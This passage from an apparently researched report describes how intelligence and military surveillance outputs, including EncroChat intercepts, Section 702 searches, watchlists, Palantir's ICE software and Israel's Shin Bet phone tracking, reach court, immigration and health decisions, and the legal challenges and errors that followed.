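French law lets criminal investigators use state hacking tools protected by national defence secrecy. The Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, upheld this in April 2022. It reasoned that the defence still sees the judge's authorisation and the captured messages, and that revealing the technique would weaken the intelligence services. Seeing this material helps a defendant dispute what a message means, but it is less help if he says that messages are missing or that the software attributed another user's words to him.

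The hidden method also complicated the question of whether EncroChat messages were admissible in Britain, where the prosecution generally can't use communications intercepted during transmission as evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal admitted the messages because it found that the software had copied them from storage on the phones. The defence disputed this, but experts on both sides had to infer how the software worked without examining it.

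Defendants outside France can rarely challenge the French operation in their own courts. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2023 that Dutch judges should generally trust France to have acted lawfully and leave that question to the French courts. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from two people prosecuted in Britain because they had not first used the remedies available in France. Those remedies may be legally adequate, but using them means hiring a French lawyer and facing the same national defence secrecy.

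On 30 April 2024, in a case referred by a Berlin court, the Court of Justice ruled that a German prosecutor did not need a judge's order to request data that France already held, if German law would allow the same request between German authorities. The Court also required France to notify Germany when it intercepted phones in Germany, so that Germany could object.

It then set a limit that applies directly to secret tools. A criminal court must disregard evidence that the defendant cannot comment on effectively and that is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. A message that only supports fingerprints and witness statements may therefore remain in evidence, but a conviction based almost entirely on EncroChat messages would be vulnerable if the defendant had no real means of testing them.

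The Court did not say how much technical information a defendant needs to comment effectively on evidence, which leaves national judges wide discretion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted EncroChat evidence in 2022 and did so again in January 2025. The requirement for effective comment could matter more for an AI output than for a message, because a defendant can read and explain his alleged messages but can say very little about a risk score without knowing what produced it.

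### Where AI comes in

Official accounts of Section 702 describe searches by name, phone number, email address or keyword, and do not mention a machine-learning model that ranks Americans' messages for the FBI. Such a model would probably be hard to run on the FBI's main search system, which staff described to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "brittle".

The inspector general's report describes machine learning mainly as a compliance aid. A federal privacy board had suggested using it to audit searches, and developers of a training tool were exploring whether it could help agents write their justifications. Such help could produce clearer records, but it may also make weak facts look stronger to the lawyer who has to approve the search.

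Other official documents show a little more. The Justice Department's public AI inventory has listed a system that prioritises tips from the public to the FBI. Such inventories exclude national security systems, so they can't show whether intelligence agencies sort intercepts in the same way. GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics describes AI as a way to help analysts cope with growing volumes of data, but most of its examples are possible uses. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, has described a model trained to pick out death threats among messages from encrypted phones, so that police could read those first.

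American search rules may not fit such a system. RISAA's approval and audit duties apply when someone uses a search term to retrieve stored communications. A model that scans every stored message might put the Ohio student's at the top of an analyst's list without anyone typing her name. It is unclear whether that counts as a search about an American, and the FBI's unlogged filter shows that an agency can interpret such rules in its own favour for some time before its lawyers notice.

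## How do military and intelligence results reach border and immigration decisions?

Intelligence results reach border decisions mostly through watchlists, and they do so more easily than they reach courtrooms. Border officials can act on suspicion that would not support an arrest, foreigners abroad have few legal rights against a refusal, and the reasons are often classified. A traveller whom an airline turns away, or an applicant whose visa a consulate refuses, can rarely ask a judge where the evidence came from, as a criminal defendant can.

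### From an analyst's suspicion to an officer's screen

An entry on the US terrorist watchlist usually begins when an analyst or agent nominates someone by sending a name and supporting information to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of suspected international terrorists. The centre passes names and identifying details to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which decides whether to add them to the watchlist. The normal standard is reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that, with reasonable inferences, suggest a link to terrorism. A hunch is not supposed to be enough, but the nominating agency needs far less evidence than a prosecutor would.

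The Threat Screening Center then sends watchlist entries to the systems that officials use for visas, airline passengers, police stops and border checks. An officer of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sees identifying details and an instruction, while the classified reasons for the listing stay with the intelligence agencies. The officer can call the centre to confirm that the traveller is the person on the list, but the call doesn't establish whether that person should be on it.

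In 2013 the screening centre rejected only about 1 per cent of nearly 469,000 nominations, according to figures the government disclosed in a lawsuit. The low rate could mean that nominating agencies applied the standard carefully or that reviewers seldom questioned them. CBS News reported in 2023 that the list had grown to about two million people, most of them foreigners.

In the court cases below, people wrote the nominations, and border officers found them through ordinary database searches. An AI system could also select candidates for nomination, and the border officer would see no difference.

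Intelligence can also reach airports as rules for selecting passengers, instead of as names on a watchlist. Under a programme called Quiet Skies, the Transportation Security Administration chose passengers for extra screening using fixed rules based on intelligence about how terrorists travel. Air marshals followed some of them onto their flights, although these passengers were not on the watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the agency, ended the programme in June 2025. It said that Quiet Skies had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single attack.

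### *Ibrahim v. DHS*

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport in January 2005 to catch a flight. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the No Fly List, the part of the watchlist that bars people from boarding aircraft.

The FBI agent nominated her for the No Fly List by mistake. He meant to add her to a visa lookout list and to lists that the United States shared with Canada and Australia. The form told him to tick the lists she should *not* join, but he ticked the ones he wanted and left the No Fly List box empty. He learned of the error at a deposition in 2013, more than eight years later.

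Officials took Ibrahim off the No Fly List almost at once, and she flew to Malaysia the next day. But the State Department revoked her visa that month, and when she applied for another in 2009, a consular officer refused it and wrote "Terrorist" on the form. She could sue in an American court only because an appeals court found that her years at Stanford had given her a substantial connection to the United States, so a foreigner who had never lived there probably could not have sued.

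In 2014, after a trial in which the government conceded that she posed no threat, Judge William Alsup ordered officials to trace and correct every record derived from the agent's mistake, and to certify that they had done so. He compared false watchlist information to a bad credit report that spreads through connected databases and never goes away. Correcting the original entry is not enough, because each agency that copied it may have used it to make its own decision.

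Even this order did not fully clear Ibrahim. Officials had put her back on the wider watchlist in 2009 under an exception to the reasonable suspicion standard, and the government treated the exception's content as a state secret. The trial exposed the agent's error because there was a form and a witness, but it could not test the 2009 decision in the same way.

### *FBI v. Fikre*

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who attended a mosque in Portland, Oregon, alleges that FBI agents met him while he was in Sudan and told him he was on the No Fly List. He says they offered to take him off the list if he would inform on other members of the mosque, and that he refused. He also alleges that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request.

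Fikre sued, and in 2016 the government removed him from the list without explanation. It then argued that the case was over, since he could fly again. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's lawsuit continue. The government had not disclosed what he had done to be listed, so its declaration could not rule out that he would do the same thing again, perhaps something as ordinary as attending a mosque, and lose his right to fly again. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful or order the government to give its reasons. Still, the ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid a judgment by removing a name shortly before a court can examine the listing.

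Most people on the watchlist face delays and questioning, which are harder to challenge than a ban on flying. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), US citizens said that the watchlist had led to long detentions at the border. A federal appeals court rejected their claim, holding that such delays did not deprive them of a liberty protected by the Constitution's guarantee of due process. DHS runs a complaints programme for travellers, but it generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on a list. Since 2015, however, Americans barred from flying have been able to learn that they are on the No Fly List, and they sometimes receive an unclassified summary of the reasons.

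A listing can affect people well beyond airports. The next section describes how officials put immigrants' names on a Social Security list in 2025.

### Fingerprints and faces from war zones

American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan used handheld devices to record fingerprints, irises and faces. The records went into a Defense Department database in West Virginia, which exchanges searches with the DHS database that holds the fingerprints of visa applicants and travellers. The fingerprints a man gave at a checkpoint near Kandahar can therefore come up as a match when he applies for a visa years later.

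A correct match shows that soldiers once met this man, but not why. They recorded detainees and suspected bomb makers, but also job applicants at military bases and villagers who passed through checkpoints. Commanders wanted to recognise an insurgent who turned up in a second village under another name, so it made sense to record almost everyone. The reason for the record matters more to a visa officer than the match itself, and it may be explained only in a few words that a soldier typed in a hurry.

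The case for sharing such data is strong when the record is specific. Waad Alwan, an Iraqi, entered the United States as a refugee in 2009 and settled in Bowling Green, Kentucky. His fingerprints were on part of an unexploded roadside bomb that American troops had recovered in Iraq in 2005, but nobody had matched them to him when he applied. The FBI found the prints after it began investigating him, and he received a 40-year sentence for terrorism offences. An earlier match would have given immigration officials a good reason to refuse him.

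Military data can still fail to reach officials when they need it. In February 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the National Counterterrorism Center had not checked people evacuated from Afghanistan against all of the department's data before they entered the United States. Army analysts who checked later found 50 evacuees whose records indicated potentially significant security concerns, though some of these people may have been harmless.

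In all these cases the military passed on data, and sometimes a match. Fingerprint comparison is much older than modern AI, but current face recognition relies on models trained on data. A face match therefore adds doubt about whether the person is the one in the record to the existing doubt about why soldiers recorded that person. An officer who sees only "match" can't tell these two doubts apart.

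### Battlefield lists in the Schengen Information System

European border guards and police search the Schengen Information System (SIS), a shared database of alerts on people and objects. Some of its alerts on suspected foreign fighters come from material that American and allied forces captured during the wars in Syria and Iraq, including phones, computers and Islamic State paperwork such as registration forms for recruits. The United States shared much of this material through Operation Gallant Phoenix, an intelligence centre in Jordan where soldiers, intelligence officers and police from many countries worked on it together.

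Europol received lists of names but could not itself enter them in the Schengen Information System (SIS). A member state had to adopt each name as its own alert, and some states were reluctant to do so when the person had no connection to their country. In 2020 the European Commission said that information trusted foreign governments had supplied on about 1,000 non-EU fighters was still missing from SIS.

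A 2022 EU regulation created a new type of entry, the information alert. Europol may propose one on a non-EU citizen, based on data from a foreign government or an international organisation, after assessing the data's reliability. A member state then verifies the proposal as far as it can and decides whether to enter the alert. An officer whose check matches an alert reports where, when and why the check took place. The officer may do more only if national law allows it.

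Under this procedure, two bodies must consider the information before an officer sees it, a safeguard the lorry driver in the first section lacked. But both may rely on the same foreign summary. A captured form could give only a recruit's assumed name, and officials may spell an Arabic name several ways in Latin letters. If the original document stays with an American agency, the member state can check whether the proposal is consistent, but it can't easily check whether the form belonged to the driver.

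### Vetting travellers against intercepted messages

A watchlist check can flag only travellers whom somebody has already nominated to the list. The 2024 act that tightened the rules on the FBI's searches of communications intercepted under Section 702 also let intelligence agencies search those communications for signs that a traveller is dangerous. It required procedures that allow vetting of "all non-United States persons who are being processed for travel", as quoted in the American Immigration Council's *Congress Expands Warrantless Surveillance of Immigrants Traveling to the US*.

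In outline, a foreigner applies for permission to travel and gives a name, passport number, email address and perhaps a phone number. An intelligence agency uses these as search terms. If the search returns nothing, the application proceeds. If it returns messages, an analyst reads them and decides whether to report a concern to the officials who rule on the application. The applicant may see a refusal, but not the search or the concern behind it. The National Vetting Center, which DHS set up in 2018, coordinates this kind of exchange between intelligence agencies and immigration officials for several immigration programmes.

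An FBI agent needs specific facts before searching for an American, but the vetting provision covers every foreigner who wants to travel to the United States. For that reason, Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, called for an end to "suspicionless" vetting searches. The government can answer that nobody has a right to a visa, that it already checks applicants in other ways, and that agencies collected the messages lawfully. This answer is weaker for the people applicants correspond with. A search for a grandmother's email address may bring up her messages to a son in Chicago whom nobody was searching for.

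The scale also differs greatly from that of the FBI's searches. The American Immigration Council counts more than 10.4 million temporary visas in one fiscal year shortly before the change. If analysts wrongly raised concerns about one applicant in a thousand, they would affect more than 10,000 people in such a year. There are no public figures on how many searches the agencies run for vetting or how many refusals follow.

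The surveillance court found the new procedures difficult enough to seek help. In July 2024 it appointed outside lawyers to advise it on the NSA's travel-vetting rules and on another point about the new act, according to ODNI. ODNI has published the court's opinion, issued that September.

The Congressional Research Service lists traveller vetting among the permitted uses of Section 702 before it lapsed. Like collection, vetting can probably continue until the current court approval runs out in March 2027, though the government has not published details. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats,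 Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also wanted to renew it before the new Congress meets. The public argument has centred on requiring a warrant for searches about Americans, which would not change the vetting of foreigners.

### Palantir's systems at ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, has used Palantir's software for more than a decade. ICE investigators began with tools similar to Gotham, and later systems were more and more specific to immigration work.

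| System | What it does | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | Searched and linked records for ICE's criminal investigators from the early 2010s; ICE has since moved to another system | DHS privacy assessments |
| Investigative Case Management (ICM) | Holds investigators' case files and connects to other databases | Contracts since 2014; court filings |
| ImmigrationOS | Helps select people for deportation and track departures | A 2025 contract worth about $30 million |
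| ELITE | Maps possible targets, with a dossier and an address score for each | A leaked user guide; sworn testimony; the DHS list of AI uses |

FALCON is the clearest example of a transferred tool among the four. ICE commissioned ImmigrationOS and ELITE for its own purposes, so they show how a supplier's intelligence business led to immigration work rather than how ICE adopted an existing military product.

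Palantir's work for ICE also expanded from criminal investigations to deportations. ICE has a separate branch for each, and Palantir told Amnesty International in 2020 that it worked for the criminal branch, Homeland Security Investigations, and not for the deportation branch. The distinction was already imperfect, since documents that the campaign group Mijente published in 2019 linked ICM to an operation in which agents arrested more than 400 people, many of them relatives or sponsors of children who had crossed the border alone. By April 2025 the company had openly dropped the distinction. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* describes internal messages and a company wiki that showed a six-month project to help find people whom officials had flagged for deportation. ICE published a procurement document describing ImmigrationOS the same day.

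Each contract extended a system that ICE already had, and together the contracts turned software for investigating crimes into software for choosing whom to deport. This change comes close to Koops's definition of function creep.

### ELITE and the address score

In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE was using software called ELITE to decide which neighbourhoods to raid. It then published a version of the software's user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The software fills a map with possible deportation targets, and an officer selects one. According to a 404 Media article reposted on Poliverso, this opens a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and address. The officer also sees the source of the address and an "address confidence score".

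The guide gives example scores of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100, according to an extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. The score depends on where the address came from and how old the data is. Sources can include the Department of Health and Human Services, the office that handles citizenship applications, and "CLEAR". The guide does not explain "CLEAR", but Thomson Reuters sells a data product with that name.

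A fixed formula could produce such a score without any machine learning. The score would be a probability only if ICE had compared past scores with the addresses where officers found people, and ICE has published no such comparison. The score also does not show whether the person may lawfully be deported. Suppose a clinic updated a woman's address in March and she moved in April. The old address might still score highly in May because the record is recent and comes from a trusted source, but officers who went there would find another family.

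Part of the data comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) describes an agreement that would let ICE receive personal data on nearly 80 million patients. Researchers at KFF, a health policy organisation, think it may be impossible to separate out immigrants without lawful status, so the data would cover many citizens too. Moving data from a health programme to an enforcement tool raises the problem of purpose limitation, even though no exempt body supplies the result.

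A group of states sued the government over the data, and EFF, a digital rights organisation, asked the judge to block its use for deportations. In August 2025 the judge did so for the states that had sued. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details, but not medical information. Those details include addresses, which are all that is needed to calculate ELITE's score.

In a case over a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, where agents pulled a woman from a van, ICE officials testified about how they used the ELITE app and about finding vehicles registered to people who had "either a criminal or immigration nexus". A registration identifies a vehicle's owner, who may not be the person in it. In February 2026 the judge restricted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon to cases where officers had grounds to think the person would escape. The order limited what officers could do after finding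 someone, but not their use of the app.

Five ICE officials told The Intercept that every deportation officer's phone comes with the ELITE app, and that officers who had not completed background checks could use it (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026). Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse and protecting privacy. These claims come from press interviews, most of them anonymous, and no court has tested them.

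DHS and Palantir did not respond to The Intercept or, earlier in the year, to Bove. Palantir has said in general that its customers control their own data and decide how to use its software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has previously defended such work by citing serious crime and national security.

The government has confirmed some of this in the DHS inventory of AI uses for 2025, published in January 2026. The inventory includes ELITE and describes AI that extracts addresses from documents such as arrest records and warrants. ELITE may therefore use AI to extract addresses but ordinary arithmetic to calculate the score. The inventory also lists a Palantir tool that uses a language model to summarise and translate tips from the public, and Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for officers in the field.

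That could matter for the safeguards in the White House memorandum on AI use, which depend on whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. ICE could argue that an address only tells officers where to look and that they decide on the spot whether to arrest anyone. But the choice of address is the decision that matters to someone whose door they knock on by mistake.

### Observers in the case files

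ICM gained a new kind of subject in 2026. During an immigration operation in Maine that January, Xenia Pantos stopped their spouse's car for a few minutes to watch federal agents. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS called Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams. Williams said he warned that people who did such things "are getting added to a domestic terrorist watch list". *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that DHS declined to comment on the couple's account.

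In March the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car. A CBP officer took their phones and keys for about an hour. He asked Williams to describe her own car, which they were not driving, and seemed to check her answers against his screen. The couple concluded that a record of the January encounter had reached the border.

Evidence from a federal lawsuit supports them. Protect Democracy, a legal group, filed its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) on 2 October for the couple and two other observers. The motion describes records on Williams in ICM and in TECS, the system that border officers search. An agent identified as J.C. had classified her under a label redacted in the public version. According to the motion, that record led to the border stop.

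Wired reported on the filing the same day. McKay (2026) summarises that report in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*, writing that J.C. allegedly created profiles of six observers, while the government counted eight. He tagged two people whom agents had filmed in a car park as "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor". The suit also alleges that he sent their photographs to a CBP officer for face recognition and ran a plaintiff's number plate through a commercial database.

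At a February hearing, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that "There is no database for protesters". He repeated the denial in a letter of 21 April, but added that ICE keeps official government records on people it encounters but doesn't arrest. These denials are narrower than they sound, because ICE can keep an observer's details in an ordinary investigation file without having a separate list of protesters. DHS told Wired that the claim was "meritless" and that the lawsuit rested on a lie about a database of domestic terrorists.

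A similar gap appeared in court. In March a government lawyer said a search of federal records had found nothing on the first two plaintiffs, Colleen Fagan and Elinor Hilton, Mother Jones (2026) reported. That may have been accurate because, according to the October motion, J.C. tried and failed to create a record on Hilton, and Williams had not yet joined the case.

The judge refused emergency relief on 23 March. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) explains that he had seen no evidence of the alleged database and thought ICE agents were less likely to repeat their conduct because the agency had disavowed it. The plaintiffs now have documents and testimony, though only from agents on two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. They say a DHS witness testified that threatening someone with a domestic terrorist designation could be an appropriate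 technique. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the incidents were isolated, contrary to policy and not unconstitutional retaliation.

The plaintiffs want the court to make DHS archive Williams's records, remove the label, and bar officials from restoring it without an independent and lawful reason. Like the order in *Ibrahim*, this order would also cover the systems that copied the information. According to Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), the last filing on the request was on 16 October, and its case page listed no ruling by late November.

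The problem may extend beyond Maine. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) describes a separate case alleging a national policy of retaliation. Several observers also told Joffe-Block that they had lost their place in a fast-track border programme after encounters with agents. None of this shows that an AI system labelled anyone a threat. An agent typed the label, and the software made it available to a border officer who had no way to judge it.

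### Military sensors at the border

Some military technology reached the US border long before today's AI. CBP has flown Predator B drones, a version of a military aircraft, since 2005. It later fitted some with VADER, a radar that the Pentagon's research agency developed to detect people planting roadside bombs in Afghanistan. The radar detects movement on the ground but can't identify anyone, so at worst, its errors at the border waste a patrol's time.

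Direct military support grew in 2025. In April, Reuters reported that two intelligence agencies, one that operates spy satellites and one that analyses their images, were helping to watch the Mexican border, and both confirmed it. They did not disclose how much they use AI to sort the images or what they pass to the Border Patrol. The Pentagon also has Maven, an AI platform from Palantir that finds possible targets in imagery and other data. No public contract or court record shows that Maven has selected people for the Border Patrol to stop.

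The clearest recent evidence of soldiers' observations leading to civilian cases comes from border enforcement that involves no AI. In April 2025 the government began turning strips of land along the border into military zones, where troops may hold trespassers until civilian officers arrive. Prosecutors then charged migrants with entering military property as well as crossing illegally. In May a federal magistrate judge in New Mexico dismissed dozens of the military trespass charges because the government had not shown that the migrants knew they were in a military zone.

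## How have intelligence tools been used in health, welfare and tax decisions?

When an intelligence result means that someone has to stay at home, or loses a bank account or a food ration, that person may first hear of it in a text message or at a shop counter. A migrant charged with trespassing in a military zone can at least ask a judge to examine the charge.

There is little public evidence of intelligence tools being used in these decisions, especially for welfare. There is no well-documented case of a military or intelligence AI system scoring individual benefit claims. The best-known scandals over automated welfare decisions, including Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, involved civilian tax and benefits data. Criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service have used Palantir's software since 2018, but to build criminal cases, not to set tax bills.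 The best evidence comes from a health programme in Israel.

### Phone tracking in Israel

In March 2020, confirmed coronavirus cases in Israel rose from half a dozen to 178 within two weeks (Cahane, *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*, 2021). The government ordered the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to help find people who had been near patients. The service already had a phone-tracking system for counter-terrorism, which Israelis call "the Tool", according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). A 2002 law gave the service bulk access to phone companies' records, so it could trace ordinary citizens without building anything new.

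The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the name, identity number and contact details of each person who tested positive, as Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021) describes. The Shin Bet looked up where that person's phone had been over the previous two weeks and searched for other phones that had come within two metres of it for at least 15 minutes. It sent the results to the ministry, which texted the contacts an order to quarantine at home, normally for 14 days.

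This was an output transfer. The Shin Bet's system compared places and times, and nothing made public shows that it used a learned model.

Location data could not show whether a wall or ceiling had separated two people, so Israel's security service flagged some neighbours on different floors of the same building as close contacts. If a patient gave an out-of-date phone number, the service could also trace the wrong phone. The State Comptroller of Israel's 2020 audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, recommended that testing staff confirm which number each person had used in the preceding 14 days.

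People who thought a message was wrong could appeal to the Health Ministry, which forwarded appeals to the Shin Bet. They had to stay in quarantine until they received an answer, so an appeal that succeeded after a week spared them only half the quarantine. They could offer little evidence beyond their own account of where they had been, because the Shin Bet kept its method secret. The comptroller wanted the ministry to word its messages more precisely and the Shin Bet to use the appeals to look for faults in its tools.

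In 2021, Supreme Court judges noted that about 40 per cent of the messages had been found, on examination, to be unjustified. The figure probably covers only messages that recipients contested, since it is unlikely that anyone rechecked them all, so it is not an error rate for the whole programme. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, told Arab News that the tracking had wrongly quarantined at least 100,000 people. That would be roughly a tenth of the people it sent into quarantine from July 2020.

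### How many infected people did the tracking find?

By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had examined the contacts of 43,250 patients and located 499,577 people, of whom 17,719 tested positive. About 28 people had to quarantine for each infection found. When investigators interviewed patients about whom they had met, the figure was about four.

| Source of the figures | Phone contacts who tested positive | Interview contacts who tested positive |
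|---|---|---|
| Comptroller's audit, summer 2020 | 3.5% | About 24% |
| Shin Bet's reply to the audit, September 2020 | 4.6% | Not given |
| Health Ministry, second round of tracking, adjusted for family members and duplicates | 7.3% | Not given |
| Health Ministry totals from July 2020 | 4.8% (46,000 of 950,000) | 7.0% (63,000 of 900,000) |

Interviews were almost seven times as productive as phone tracking according to the comptroller's figures, but only about one and a half times as productive according to the ministry's totals. Altshuler disputes the ministry's totals, and her own analysis of official data found that the Shin Bet identified far fewer infected people than human tracers did. The two counts may differ partly because of how they treat households, since interviews readily identify family members, who catch the virus from a patient more often than strangers on a bus do.

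The comptroller warned that the low ratio pointed to a very wide quarantine that could include many people who had never been close to a patient. Matches who didn't catch the virus were not necessarily errors, though, because most people who spend 15 minutes near a patient don't catch it.

The tracking looks better when measured by the number of people it found. *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) reported that it had found three times as many exposed people as traditional methods. A system that flags people more freely will always do well on that measure. The comptroller credited the Shin Bet with locating almost 30 per cent of verified patients, while the agency put its share at 40 to 60 per cent of patients who were not relatives of other patients. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have gone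 undetected without the tracking, since some would have felt ill and taken a test anyway.

Speed was a better argument for phone tracking, because human contact tracing was working poorly in mid-2020. The Jerusalem Post's *Comptroller* reports that Israel had one investigator for every 9,000 residents, while Germany had one for every 4,000. The auditors looked at 76 investigations and found that 64 per cent had started four days after the positive test, although tracing is most useful within one or two days. In 22 of the 76, investigators had asked only about the patient's family. A fast but inaccurate list can be worth having under those conditions, and the comptroller recommended combining phone tracking with human tracing instead of dropping it.

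As a precaution, the service kept the health data on separate servers, let only a few dozen employees see it, and deleted it after seven days, a period later extended to 14. Its lawyers reported regularly to the state attorney and to the head of the parliamentary subcommittee on intelligence. The comptroller still found four incidents in which the service had broken rules in ways that could affect privacy. The programme also harmed security by disrupting the normal work of one department and exposing some of the service's capabilities.

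### What the Supreme Court changed

On 19 March 2020, two days after the tracking began, the Court ordered it to stop at noon on 24 March unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up committees that could supervise the Shin Bet. Israel had just held an election, and the committees did not yet exist. The Knesset created them on the last day.

The government then moved the programme from emergency regulations to the Shin Bet's statute, which lets ministers give the service extra tasks to protect essential national security interests. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (26 April 2020), the Supreme Court of Israel accepted that an epidemic could fall under that clause, but only while it posed a severe and imminent danger. The government would need a new law to continue the programme beyond the end of April. Chief Justice Esther Hayut considered the intrusion especially severe because a security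 service was tracking citizens who meant no harm, and because the method was compulsory and not fully transparent. To protect confidential sources, the judges also ruled, by two votes to one, that journalists who tested positive could be tracked only with their consent.

The first round of tracking ended on 8 June. A second began on 1 July, when infections were rising again. A new law that came into force that month allowed the government to authorise the tracking for up to 21 days at a time if it was necessary and no suitable alternative existed. The law also provided for appeals and required the government to develop a civilian tool. The 2020 judgment therefore changed who had to approve the programme and added conditions, but the Shin Bet continued to match phones in much the same way.

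The conditions had little effect. The government renewed the authorisation so routinely that Verfassungsblog calls the renewals effectively automatic. Mondaq's *Israeli Gov't prolongs use of Shabak for epidemiological investigations* reports that Israel's privacy regulator also objected. When the Knesset dissolved in December 2020, a constitutional rule extended the law without a vote.

The civilian alternative was a voluntary phone app called the Shield. In August 2020 it had about 900,000 users in a country with some 5.6 million smartphones. In one week that summer, more people deleted it than installed it. Verfassungsblog argues that having the Shin Bet available made the government less motivated to invest in alternatives.

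On 1 March 2021 the Court ruled again. The vote was six to one, according to *Surveillance Technology against COVID19*, published by Israel's mission in Geneva. The Court did not strike down the law but held that the government had used it unreasonably and disproportionately. Ministers had set no clear criteria and had not considered vaccination, the growth of human tracing or a possible civilian tool. From 14 March the Shin Bet could track contacts only for patients who would not give the information themselves. According to the Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*, it could also do so for patients who could not remember enough for an interview to work. Justice Isaac Amit, quoted by Michigan Public (2021), wrote that no other Western democracy had enlisted its secret service against the pandemic.

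This judgment did change what the Shin Bet could do, and the Knesset ended the measure within weeks (Ravia and Hammer, 2021, *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking*). By then the government had less reason to resist. The Shin Bet had announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the tracking because the Health Ministry's own tracing had improved (Yasur Beit-Or and Kahana, 2020, *Shin Bet to phase out corona patients' phone tracing*). A follow-up audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2021) found that from November 2020 investigations started on average within five to 12 hours of a positive result.

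When the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government used emergency regulations to bring the tracking back for a few days. Restarting an emergency use is easier than starting one, because the service already knows how to do it and officials have a precedent.

### Living people in the US death file

The intelligence link is less certain in the American case. In April 2025 DHS sent the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, a list of about 6,000 immigrants, and the agency recorded them as dead. The immigrants had obtained Social Security numbers to work while on parole, a temporary permission to stay in the country. *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (Axios, 2025) cites a White House official who said they were on the FBI's terrorist watchlist or had FBI criminal records. A news article on the website of Rep. Neal's office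 (2025) noted that the administration had provided no evidence of this. No public document links the list to an AI system.

In a whistleblower disclosure released by Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026), Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior official at the agency, said his office refused to enter the deaths because nobody had shown that the people were dead. He said an agency lawyer also advised that entering them would be illegal. According to Schofield, staff under the chief information officer, Scott Coulter, entered them anyway and gave everyone the same date of death, 8 March 2025.

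Those staff had estimated that checking the list would take at least a few days. After Coulter told them the White House was calling him about it, they finished by the next morning. They checked whether the names and birth dates matched the Social Security numbers and found about 40 discrepancies. Nobody at the agency had to confirm that the people were terrorists or criminals. The Washington Post, quoted in the disclosure, found a 13-year-old on the list. Staff who later looked up some of the youngest people found no sign of any crime.

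A date of death in the Social Security Administration's main file passes automatically to its Death Master File. The government sells a version of this file to banks and credit companies, as American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* explains. According to Schofield, a living person listed in it can lose access to bank accounts, credit cards, benefits, health care and legal work almost at once. To correct the entry, they must go to a Social Security office and prove they are alive, and getting an appointment can take weeks. Immigrants whom the government wants to deport also have good reason to avoid government offices.

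Nearly three dozen people had gone to a Social Security office and won reinstatement by 18 April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. The agency removed the rest of the death entries in early June. Later that month, it added a special indicator to the same people's records, showing that they might have received their Social Security numbers properly but had no current immigration status. The indicator is much less harmful than a death entry, but it keeps the original list in use.

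The reason for the list had also changed. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) put the number of people at 6,231 and quoted SSA's explanation that DHS had called them "no longer lawfully present because their parole status has ended". The inspector general's letter does not mention the watchlist or criminal records. The inspector general's audit office decided not to examine the matter further.

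Even the claim about parole may be wrong for some of them. That April, DHS sent emails ending parole for many people who had entered through appointments on a government app. A federal judge held those terminations unlawful in March 2026, and in July she sanctioned DHS for failing to undo them before ending the same people's parole again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS sends parole termination and self-deportation notices to people paroled*. Nobody has established how many of the 6,231 were in that group.

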